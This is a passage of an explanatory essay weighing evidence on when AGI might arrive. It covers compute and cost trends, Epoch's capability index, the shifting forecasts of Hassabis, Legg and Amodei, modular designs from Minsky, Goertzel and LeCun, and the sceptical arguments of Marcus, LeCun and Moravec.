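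One reply is that prices are falling. According to Genewein and colleagues, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped five- to tenfold a year since 2023 by one estimate, and thirteenfold by another, partly because suppliers compete. In November 2026 a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost per task, eleven weeks after Astra's release. If prices fall about tenfold a year, developers can afford about ten times as much thinking each year as the year before. That is much slower than the jump of 2024 and 2025, so the reply answers only part of Ord's argument.

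80,000 Hours replies more broadly that each time a method ran into diminishing returns, companies found another one to scale. They scaled up text prediction first, then training on human feedback, then reasoning. 80,000 Hours admits that whether they will find the next method in time is the fundamental unknown. Three successes are some evidence that they will, though nobody can say in advance what the method will be.

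### What Epoch's index shows

If Ord's argument covered everything that affects AI progress, progress should have slowed in 2026. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, produces the index.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
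| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

Astra's value comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch recalculates every score when new results come in, so published values change slightly. GPT-4 has also appeared at 125.8 and Astra at 167.

Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, while the best models without the extra reasoning stage have improved by only 6. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra was 16 points in thirteen months, in line with the trend. So the slowdown that Ord's argument led many analysts to expect had not appeared by September 2026. But the index doesn't account for cost. Developers could have kept up the trend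 by spending increasing amounts on each point, as Ord would predict.

Epoch AI builds the index by fitting a statistical model that gives each AI system a number for its capability and each benchmark two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch chooses the numbers that best fit all the benchmark results together. A system that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score, and Epoch infers which benchmarks are hard from the results. It then scales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

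Only differences between scores are meaningful, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the index. Epoch could have chosen two other anchor values for the scale, so a score of 166 is not 66% better than a score of 100. In principle, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that equality comes from Epoch's statistical model, and nobody can measure it directly. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

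Small differences are also unreliable. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so Astra's two-point lead over the newer Claude Fable 5.1 means little. The overall score also doesn't show differences between fields. Lee puts Astra at a record 170 in mathematics but at 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

More seriously, developers know many of the benchmarks and can train for them, so scores may rise faster than ability. Epoch runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which guards against companies publishing only their best results but doesn't stop them from training for the tests. The index, like Legg and Hutter's formula, also doesn't mark the human level. If the trend continues, the best model of September 2028 will score about 194, but nobody knows whether AGI corresponds to a score of 180, 250 or something the index cannot measure.

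### Data, chips, power and money

The trend also depends on inputs that keep growing. Genewein and colleagues divide that growth into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms let developers reach the same result with about a third of the computing. Multiplying these factors gives 11.25, which they round down to roughly tenfold annual growth in "effective compute." At that rate, effective compute would be a thousand times its 2026 level by the end of the decade. The gain from algorithms is especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that developers need about a sixth of the computing each year to reach the same capability, which would double the overall rate.

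Comparing this with the index suggests a gain of roughly 14 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, the index would rise about 7 points a year at that rate. A straight line on Epoch's chart therefore depends on exponential growth in the resources companies put in, and that growth might stop for several reasons.

A shortage of data could slow progress, because the supply of good text is limited. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this fairly smoothly by letting models produce their own training data through trial and error, in simulations and in the real world. This works well for proofs and computer programs, which a machine can check, but less well for business decisions whose results take a year to arrive, so the shortage may slow some abilities much more than others.

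Chips and electricity are a harder limit. In April 2026 Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. As 80,000 Hours explains, the AI industry has grown so fast partly by taking over chips, power and technical staff that used to serve other purposes. At current rates, AI will use so much of all three by 2032 that little will be left to take over. After that, the industry can grow only as fast as people build new chip factories and power plants.

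Money runs short at about the same time. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run and multiplies that spending by 2.5 each year would be spending $1.5 trillion on a run eight years later. Investors would have to be very sure of the result to pay for that.

People who expect AGI within a few years can accept all of this, because their dates fall before the limits take effect. Genewein and colleagues add that even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But these savings apply to existing abilities, and AGI may need new ones. Better algorithms also come partly from experiments that use a lot of computing, so progress in algorithms could slow if spending stopped growing.

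If AGI is mainly a matter of scaling, these limits imply that it should arrive before about 2032, while the inputs are still growing quickly. If it hasn't arrived by then, people who hold this view should move their forecasts back by much more than the number of years that have passed.

### The abilities that are still missing

Language models have a good record of acquiring abilities that people said they lacked. The chatbots of 2023 got simple sums wrong, and in 2026 their successors help write new mathematical proofs. The record with agents is mixed. In early 2025 many people in the industry hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also make them good at messier jobs, such as booking a flight or organising an event. 80,000 Hours reports that this mostly did not happen. By January 2026 many users thought that Anthropic's newer systems were starting to work on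 their own, but if so, it was because Anthropic had trained them specifically on such tasks.

Optimists can read this history as evidence that missing abilities appear once a company decides to train for them, while sceptics can say that a system that needs special training for each new kind of job lacks what Chollet means by intelligence. The optimists' reading may be enough for forecasting when machines will do most desk work, as long as the list of missing abilities is short and companies can build good practice tasks for each.

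In April 2026, Hassabis named continual learning, memory and more reliable reasoning as problems that researchers still had to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Reliability looks like the kind of weakness that more training has reduced before. Continual learning looks different because developers can't just improve the network before release, as they do to make a model better at sums. They need a way for the model to keep improving after release, from one user's few examples, without losing what it already knows. Brockman thinks a model might do this by keeping notes. If he is right, engineers can solve the problem with familiar tools, and the fourth premise holds. If the network itself has to change, researchers may need a new idea, and extending an exponential curve won't predict when they will find it.

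### The dates of Hassabis, Legg and Amodei

The three men are forecasting different things. Hassabis's AGI must have every human cognitive ability, while Legg's minimal AGI has a lower threshold. Amodei avoids the term AGI and talks about "powerful AI", which he defined in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a remote worker does, including to operate laboratory equipment or robots, and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition requires more expertise than Hassabis's but less breadth, because a system could lack some everyday human ability and still qualify.

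| Forecaster | When he spoke | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | early 2025 | probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Hassabis | December 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | around 2030, perhaps sooner | about 2030 |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | three to five years | 2029–2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 |
| Legg | for many years | 50% by 2028 | even odds by 2028 |
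| Legg | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | probably by the end of 2027 |
| Amodei | October 2024 | possibly as early as 2026 | 2026 at the earliest |
| Amodei | January 2025 | two to three years | 2027–2028 |
| Amodei | June 2026 | likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | 2027–2028 |

"I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said in October 2026 in Mint's profile, *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. By then he had stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), had become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and chairman of the lab. His forecast did move nearer during 2026, but his October date is close to the one he gave in early 2025, before he moved it back by several years. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis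 Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* also notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Because the October forecast returns to an old estimate, the direction of his latest change is weak evidence by itself.

Amodei's predicted dates have hardly moved. He said two to three years in January 2025, and seventeen months later he said one or two more years of scaling. His forecast is at least not receding, unlike the "fifteen years" that AI researchers kept offering in 1970. It will be easy to check by the end of 2028.

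In November 2026, Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports, at a time of striking results in mathematics and physics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had written with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers from 1859. The proof was more than 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A week later, Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks, and the main ones succeeded. The institute that offers a prize for the problem had not yet accepted the proof.

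Even if the proof stands, it is better evidence that machines make fast progress where a program can check the answers than that minimal AGI is close. Legg's threshold concerns what people can typically do, such as learning a new card game or remembering last week's meeting, whereas no human had managed this proof in 167 years. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, were also more guarded than his 65% estimate suggests. They wrote that human-level AGI might take longer than a few years and that current methods could reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

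### Whether the forecasters' interests matter

All three forecasters work for companies that profit when investors and customers expect AGI soon. This incentive is especially clear at Anthropic. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* describes the company's recent stock-market listing as a disappointment, amid fears of an AI bubble and doubts about whether its revenue will ever cover its debts. Hassabis also admits, according to Tom's Guide, that he uses some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI seriously. The same motive may lead him to emphasize the early end of his range.

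Legg and Amodei held similar views before they had anything to sell, which is the best answer to doubts about their motives. In 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028. Amodei told a friend in 2007 that machines would surpass the human brain by 2040, according to a New York Times story relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. That date is much later than the one he gives now, so the remark shows that his general outlook is old but doesn't explain his current forecast. People with strong beliefs about AGI are also the ones most likely to start AI companies, and an early belief can be sincere but mistaken.

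Amodei has also argued for measures that could cost his company money. In June 2026 he proposed that the government should be able to block the release of frontier models that fail safety tests, and in September he called for slower progress at the frontier. A cynic would answer that strict rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. But forecasters outside the labs have also moved toward earlier dates. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates earlier in November 2026, and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and wants developers to pause.

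Anyone can check the index scores, the prices and the effective compute calculations, so the forecasters' incentives matter less for these than for claims based on what only insiders can see. Hassabis and Amodei know about models their companies have not released. That knowledge may justify their confidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

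## The claim that AGI requires joining many unsolved parts

Hassabis, Legg and Amodei expect models to gain their missing abilities in much the same way as they gained earlier ones. An older school of AI research gives a reason to doubt this. It holds that general intelligence consists of many abilities, such as perception, language, memory, common sense, planning, learning and control of a body. Researchers have not solved several of these, and solving one may not help them solve another. Even if they solved every one, they would still have to make the solutions work together, which is also an unsolved problem.

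Joining parts is hard because each one needs things from the others that its designers did not foresee. Suppose one team builds a vision program that reports the name and position of every object in a room, another builds a planner that chooses what a robot picks up, and both programs do well in their own tests. The robot then tips a cup sideways to fit it into a cupboard and spills coffee over the shelf, because the vision program never reports whether a cup is full. The engineers can add that, but later the planner will need a report of whether a plate is hot. Someone could agree that several abilities are missing and still expect them to be easy to join, so the claim that abilities are missing and the claim that joining them is hard need separate evidence.

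### Minsky's agents and Goertzel's synergy

Minsky gave this view its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He pictured a child stacking blocks. In the child's mind, a small mental process, or "agent," named Builder calls on simpler agents to find a block, grasp it and put it on the tower, and these call on simpler ones still. No single agent understands towers, and Minsky thought intelligence comes from the way great numbers of agents work together. His student Push Singh wrote that Minsky did not look for a "basic principle" behind all thinking, such as one universal method of inference.

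In *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (2004), Minsky, Singh and Sloman criticized their own field. They argued that most researchers had each developed a technique that handled one class of problem well and did poorly at almost everything else. They were convinced that no single technique would turn out to be best, and that powerful systems would use many of them together.

They were writing up a two-day meeting from 2002. Singh had proposed a test case there, again with blocks. Two children are playing, and one wants a block she can't reach. She has to judge the distance and the length of her arm, and if that fails, she has to guess whether the other child would pass her the block or wants it for his own tower. Minsky's design handled such cases with "critics", processes that detect when one way of thinking is failing and switch the system to another. Several ways of thinking run at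 once, so the new one doesn't have to start from nothing. Most people at the meeting liked the design, but two pointed out that nobody had yet said what its components would be.

Goertzel made a more specific proposal about how the parts should cooperate, which he calls cognitive synergy. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) says that a general intelligence needs different learning mechanisms for different kinds of memory, including memory for facts, skills and past episodes. When one mechanism gets stuck, typically because it has too many possibilities to check, the others help. For example, a robot with a medicine bottle that won't open could reason from general facts about bottles, but this gives it thousands of combinations of pushing, pulling and twisting. A memory of one earlier bottle narrows these to pushing and twisting together, which the robot can then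 practise using its mechanism for skills.

Goertzel expresses this in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. Roughly, two processes have synergy if it takes less effort to translate a problem from one into the other's terms, solve it there and translate the answer back than to keep working on it in the first process alone. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a later statement of the theory, adds that the processes must have access to each other's internal states. Exchanging finished answers isn't enough, since a process that receives only "no solution found" has no information about where the other one got stuck. Goertzel hoped that his formal version would lead to theorems linking synergy to general intelligence. Until someone proves them, the claim that AGI needs synergy remains a hypothesis.

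### Two-thirds of a mind

If the hypothesis is right, progress toward AGI could be almost invisible until late. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, imagined that AGI needs ten components. A system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They also made the stronger assumption that for any single task, some simple narrow program does better than an unfinished AGI. A test of partial progress would then always favour the narrow program. Since two-thirds of a brain may not be much use either, they concluded that AGI researchers shouldn't worry too much about a lack of impressive results along the way.

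That conclusion is convenient for anyone whose project has no results. Goertzel and Wigmore said they would welcome a good measure of progress, but on their account a project close to success can look the same from outside as one that will never work. Language models also count against the strict version. They lack several human abilities, yet they are useful for a huge range of tasks and have overtaken many of the narrow programs engineers wrote for those tasks. A defender could answer that a language model is a narrow system with an unusually wide range and not part of a mind, but then it is hard to say what would count as a part.

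A year later Goertzel, Bach and ten others published a more hopeful scheme in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012). They listed 14 areas of competence, from perception and memory to emotion and building things. They suggested that a system doing well on varied tasks in a quarter of the areas would be interesting progress, that half would be very substantial progress, and that at 90% its creators could say they were almost there. This seems to clash with the ten-component example, in which a system with 80% of its parts barely works. The two are compatible only if areas of competence are different from components, so that a system needs most of its components before it does well in even half the areas.

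The roadmap also contains a good test of whether a machine can combine many abilities. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, had doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Adams and colleagues' version, the robot knocks, explains itself, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but can't receive physical help. They thought a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice. The robot needs vision, speech, planning and dexterity, and they considered the main advance to be getting these to work together toward one goal.

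They knew that an engineer could pass a long list of tests by writing a separate program for each task and one more to pick the right program, which they called the "big switch statement" approach. The resulting system couldn't handle a task that isn't on the list. To make this approach harder, they included many tasks that require learning and generalising.

### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun published the most detailed recent design of this kind in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He started from the fact that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need millions of practice trials or labelled examples and still drive less reliably. He thinks the teenager already has a world model, an internal model of how things behave, and so knows that snow is slippery before ever driving on it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn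 and reason* (2022) describes six modules:

- **Configurator:** sets up the other modules for the task at hand.
- **Perception:** estimates the present state of the world from the sensors.
- **World model:** fills in what perception missed and predicts what will happen next, including the effects of possible actions.
- **Cost:** computes one number for how bad a state is. A fixed part measures immediate trouble, such as damage, and a trainable part, the critic, predicts future trouble.
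- **Actor:** proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- **Short-term memory:** keeps track of present and predicted states and their costs.

Suppose a robot with this design takes the coffee test. The configurator prepares the perception module to look for cups and machines and ignore the pictures on the wall. The actor proposes a rough plan to fill the machine, start it and pour. The robot can't tell whether the tank already holds water, so the world model predicts several results, including one in which the tank overflows. The overflow has a high cost, so the actor changes the plan to check the tank first.

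Each step of the rough plan, such as opening the lid, then becomes a goal for a lower level, where the same process chooses the arm movements to achieve it. The robot makes only the first small movement, looks again and repeats the whole procedure. If the lid sticks, the robot takes that into account when it plans again.

The world model would learn mostly from video. LeCun doesn't want it to predict every pixel, because a task like making coffee doesn't require knowing how the curtains will move. In his method, one network summarises a stretch of video, another summarises the next stretch, and a third learns to predict the second summary from the first. If every stretch got the same summary, the predictions would be easy but useless, so the training also rewards summaries that keep as much information as possible.

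LeCun's answer to the joining problem is to require every module to be differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in the module's input would alter its output. The computer can then trace a high cost back through the world model to the action that caused it, and adjust the action or the modules. The critics in Minsky's architecture choose between ways of thinking that people have designed, whereas LeCun's modules could learn what to pass to one another.

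LeCun (2022) calls his document a position paper, not a technical paper in the traditional sense. Meta AI listed questions the paper left open, including how to train the critic, use the short-term memory, and build and train the configurator. The last gap is serious because, according to VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines*, the configurator lets a single architecture handle many tasks, so joining the parts depends heavily on it.

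### How likely is it that all the parts arrive?

A list of missing parts lowers the chance of AGI soon by less if the parts are likely to arrive together. Suppose that AGI needs eight parts and that each has an 80% chance of being ready in ten years. If the parts are independent, so that success with one doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance of having all eight is 0.8^8, or about 17%. If one discovery would deliver all eight and none will come without it, the chance is 80%.

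Most people would expect something in between. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one general method produces all eight parts, and that otherwise each part has an independent 50% chance. Each part still has an 80% chance overall (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), and the chance of getting all eight is about 60% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5^8).

| How the parts are related | Chance of all eight in ten years |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 17% |
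| 20% chance of one method for all, otherwise 75% for each part | 28% |
| 60% chance of one method for all, otherwise 50% for each part | 60% |
| All arrive together or not at all | 80% |

Every row gives each part the same 80% chance, so two people can agree on the chance for each part and still disagree widely on the chance of AGI. If joining the finished parts has only a 50% chance of success in the same period, all the figures halve, and the range becomes 8% to 40%.

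The result also depends on how finely the list divides the problem. If each of the 14 areas in the 2012 roadmap has an independent 80% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all of them is 4%, but this figure is lower only because the list has more parts. Anyone who splits "memory" into two parts has to give each part a better chance than memory had as a whole. The calculation also assumes that only one set of parts can produce AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that many routes lead to it. If two independent routes each have a 17% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 31%.

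The ten-component example is the clearest version of the pessimistic case. If each of ten independent parts has an 80% chance of being finished within ten years, the most likely outcome is eight finished parts, which in the example means a badly impaired system. The argument is strong only if the parts are independent, and the history of the field offers some evidence about whether they are.

### One network in place of several programmes

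In *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, notes for a talk apparently given in 2008, Minsky complained that no program could tell a dog from a cat, recognise the objects in a typical room or answer questions that four-year-olds can answer. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories, more than a hundred of them breeds of dog. Current models can usually do everything on Minsky's list.

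Speech recognition, computer vision and translation were once separate fields with their own methods, and a specialist in one could contribute little to another. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that they tested mainly on translation. Within a few years other researchers were using it for speech, images and computer code. One discovery had advanced several of the supposedly separate parts at once, as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson.

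Sometimes the joining problem disappeared too. Before May 2024, OpenAI's voice assistant was a chain of three models. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third turned the reply into speech. The language model never received the speaker's tone of voice because the first model left it out of the text. The vision program that didn't report full cups had the same fault. OpenAI then trained a single network, GPT-4o, on text, sound and images together, so its engineers no longer had to decide what information one part should pass to the next.

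Common sense is an even more striking case. At the 2002 meeting Doug Lenat described Cyc, a database into which his team had entered more than a million everyday facts and rules. He estimated that an adult's common sense might require 100 million. Minsky was sceptical of the alternative, letting a machine with little built-in structure learn for itself. One of his examples was chatbots that tried to learn language from thousands of conversations. He said nobody knew how to do this yet, though he did not call the idea unsound. Language models later did something close to it with far more text.

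This record makes it hard to argue that the parts are fully independent, but it doesn't show that the same method will solve the rest. The method worked where networks could learn from the enormous stocks of recordings, photographs, translated documents and code that people had already produced. There is no comparable stock of data on what a hand feels while opening a stiff lid, or on how an employee's judgement changes during her first year in a job. If five of the eight parts are now finished and the other three are independent, each with an 80% chance, the chance of getting all three is 51%, about three times the original figure but well below 80%.

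### The parts come back in the harness

Engineers are also combining separate parts again. An agent that repairs software typically has a language model, a file of notes from earlier sessions, a search tool, a code editor and a set of tests that check its work. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes text between them. Companies use these extra parts instead of the model alone, which needs explaining if a single network solved the problem of joining parts. The problem may have moved from the model to the harness.

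In this arrangement, though, the model chooses which tool to use for each task, and developers train it to choose well, so part of the joining is learned. This differs from a big switch statement, where engineers would write a rule matching tools to tasks. The arrangement also resembles what Minsky wanted, because a failed test acts as one of his critics and leads the model to try a different approach.

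Goertzel's theory sets a stricter test, which these systems meet only in part. Their parts do help one another when they get stuck. A model that can't work out why its program crashes runs the program, gets an error message that identifies the faulty line, and continues from there. But the parts have no access to each other's internal states. The search tool receives a few words and returns some pages, without any information about what the model has already ruled out. If the model misunderstood the question, the tool can't detect the mistake and returns the wrong pages.

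Exchanging text may be enough. Members of a good engineering team can't see each other's thoughts either, and they manage with speech and documents. Goertzel's theory requires the parts to share internal states, but nobody has shown that a general system needs this. For desk work, where an agent can stop, read a message and reconsider, text may carry nearly everything the parts need to share. Text is less likely to be enough for pouring coffee from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, which Adams and colleagues thought might require a tight feedback loop between movement and a physical model. A robot that waited for a written report on the pot's tilt would react too late and spill the coffee.

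### What is missing in 2026

The problems Hassabis named in April were continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. LeCun's design would add a world model learned from video, and the 2012 roadmap would add touch and skilled movement. Genewein and colleagues say only that current models, though superhuman in many respects, are not yet general enough, and they leave progress in robotics out of their report.

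A missing part is an engineering problem if people know what to build and need to make it better or cheaper, and a research problem if nobody knows which method will work. More money reliably speeds up engineering, but it may not speed up the discovery of a method that works.

Making agents consistent looks mostly like an engineering problem, although the standard is high. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. More training can raise the success rate per step, and an agent that corrects its own mistakes doesn't need to get every step right the first time. Improving reasoning in mathematics and coding also looks mostly like engineering, but finding a training signal for business judgements is still a research problem.

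Memory falls between the two. Engineers can let a model take in more text at once, or save its notes and search them later, but Tom's Guide points out that assistants still lose track of important information over long tasks. Storage is cheap, so the difficulty is knowing what will matter. A customer may mention in March that her brother runs a supplier, and in September that remark may explain why she won't cancel a contract. An agent can't look up the remark if it didn't save it, and even if it saved everything, it would have to think to search for her relatives. Developers can build practice tasks that depend on such details, which makes steady improvement plausible even without a new idea.

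Continual learning is the best candidate for a research problem, unless Brockman is right that notes are enough. The world model is another candidate, and Meta AI said in 2022 that training one could be the main challenge for AI in the coming decades.

The line between research and engineering is not always sharp. Genewein and colleagues report that the roughly threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A gap that seems to need a discovery might also close through small changes. But those gains apply to existing abilities, so they are weaker evidence about an ability that no model has.

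Hassabis's four problems also overlap. A system that knew what to remember would be partway to learning on the job, and one that could check its own reasoning would be more consistent. If overlap reduced four independent problems to two, each with an 80% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all would rise from 41% to 64%. If AGI must also be able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, the list has to include touch and movement, and we learn least about those from progress with text.

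## The case that AGI is decades away

Not everyone who thinks language models will never become AGI thinks AGI is far off. In October 2024 LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with some chance of much longer, and said this hardly differed from Altman's forecast at the time. Chollet also thinks current methods lack something essential, but in 2025 he said he had cut his estimate from about ten years to about five. Marcus has suggested ten or twenty years. 80,000 Hours (2025) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that "even the skeptical view implies we're in for a wild decade or two", and points out that many people who dismiss AGI by 2030 still expect it within a couple of decades.

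Even if current methods can't produce AGI, it is decades away only if researchers will need a long time to find and develop a better one. Language models are a poor precedent for such a delay, because they developed quickly. OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018, a year after the transformer appeared, when few people outside the field had heard of either. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The next method might develop even faster, because the chips and money are already available, or nobody might think of it for thirty years.

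### Marcus on rules and familiar cases

Marcus's doubts go back to an experiment he ran in the 1990s. He trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. It learned to copy them, along with even numbers it had never seen, but when he gave it 1111, it tended to answer 1110. The network had a separate output unit for each digit, and the correct answer for the last unit had always been 0, so training had pushed that unit toward 0 whatever the input. A child who saw the same examples would conclude that the rule is "copy". Marcus argued that networks fill in the gaps between familiar cases but don't learn rules that apply to any input, and that a reliable system would have to combine a network with explicit symbols.

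Transformers don't have this particular fault. They use the same parameters at every position in a text, so a copying mechanism they learn in one place works in another. Marcus expects the same kind of failure to turn up elsewhere, and for a long time it did. In October 2024, researchers at Apple took school arithmetic problems and added remarks that didn't affect the answers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Across the whole set, such remarks cut some models' scores by up to 65%.

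In June 2025 another Apple team tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks but failed completely with more, even when the researchers supplied the method. Marcus took this as strong support for his view. Critics replied that the researchers had asked the models to write out every move, and a puzzle with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. When a critic asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models wrote a correct one. This rebuts the claim that the models had no grasp of the method, but it doesn't fully address Marcus's objection, because he wants a system that can also carry out a rule without making mistakes.

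His specific predictions have done better than his general one. In December 2022 he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up, reason unreliably about the physical world and fall short of AGI. But his March 2022 essay was called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and in the following years Epoch's index rose 40 points from GPT-4 to Astra. Claims of unreliability are also hard to refute, since a single silly mistake seems to confirm them. The useful quantities for a forecast are how often models make such mistakes and how quickly that rate is falling.

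Marcus still defends the argument. In July 2025 he wrote that models that write and run programs had vindicated him, because the program supplies the symbolic part he had always said was missing. This is a fair point about the design, but it weakens the case for a long delay, because companies added the missing part through ordinary engineering.

### LeCun on learning from text

LeCun supports his case with a calculation about how much a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves together carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes, or about 10^14. A large language model trains on about 3 × 10^13 fragments of text at roughly three bytes each, which is also about 10^14 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than 300,000 years to read that much text. So the child has received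 about as much data as the model, and nearly all of it was about how objects, people and the child's own hands behave, which is seldom described in writing.

However, most visual data is repetitive. A child who looks at a wall for a minute takes in 120 million bytes and learns very little. Children born blind receive far less data and still develop general intelligence. LeCun answers that blind children learn through touch, and that repetition is useful because a network can only learn to predict a signal that is partly predictable. Both sides may be right, in which case the byte count is a poor measure of what a learner gets from the world.

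LeCun made two predictions specific enough to check. In a January 2022 interview he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Models got this right within about a year. His other prediction was that errors would compound within a single answer, as they do over an agent's hundred-step job. If a model goes wrong at one fragment in a thousand and can't recover, an answer of 10,000 fragments has almost no chance of being right. The arithmetic is correct, but reasoning models can often recover. They routinely write answers of that length, and up to a point they do better when they write more, because they notice contradictions and go back.

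In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts sceptical claims by the kind of limit they imply. A task might be impossible for any computer, or possible but too slow to be practical. A language model might be unable to represent the solution, or able to represent it but unable to learn it from a feasible amount of data. Or thinking might not be computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments, including LeCun's, concern learning. A big enough network could contain a model of the physical world, so the open question is whether it can learn one from text.

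Since then, companies have trained models on images, sound and video as well as text, so the criticism of text-only training applies less to a system like Astra, which builds interactive 3D scenes, than to the chatbots of 2022. LeCun's own programme has also made progress. In June 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up unfamiliar objects in a laboratory it had not seen, and it succeeded in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of attempts. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. He still rejects language models as a route to human-level AI, and he now has a commercial reason to do so, just as Hassabis and Amodei have a commercial reason to argue the opposite.

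### Bodies and other people

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has refined these abilities until people use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people are not very good at it and find it hard. An engineer who judges tasks by how hard they feel to people will therefore be wrong about which are harder for machines.

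Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines and vice versa, has held up well. In 2026 a model can help prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, but nobody sells a robot that can reliably make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. However, researchers tend to discuss the tasks that fit the pattern and ignore those that don't. Multiplying large numbers fits, because it is hard for people and easy for machines, but predicting next year's stock prices is hard for both, and recognising a printed letter is easy for both. The paradox is a reason to distrust human intuition about which tasks are hard for machines, but engineers can't use it to predict which task machines will master next.

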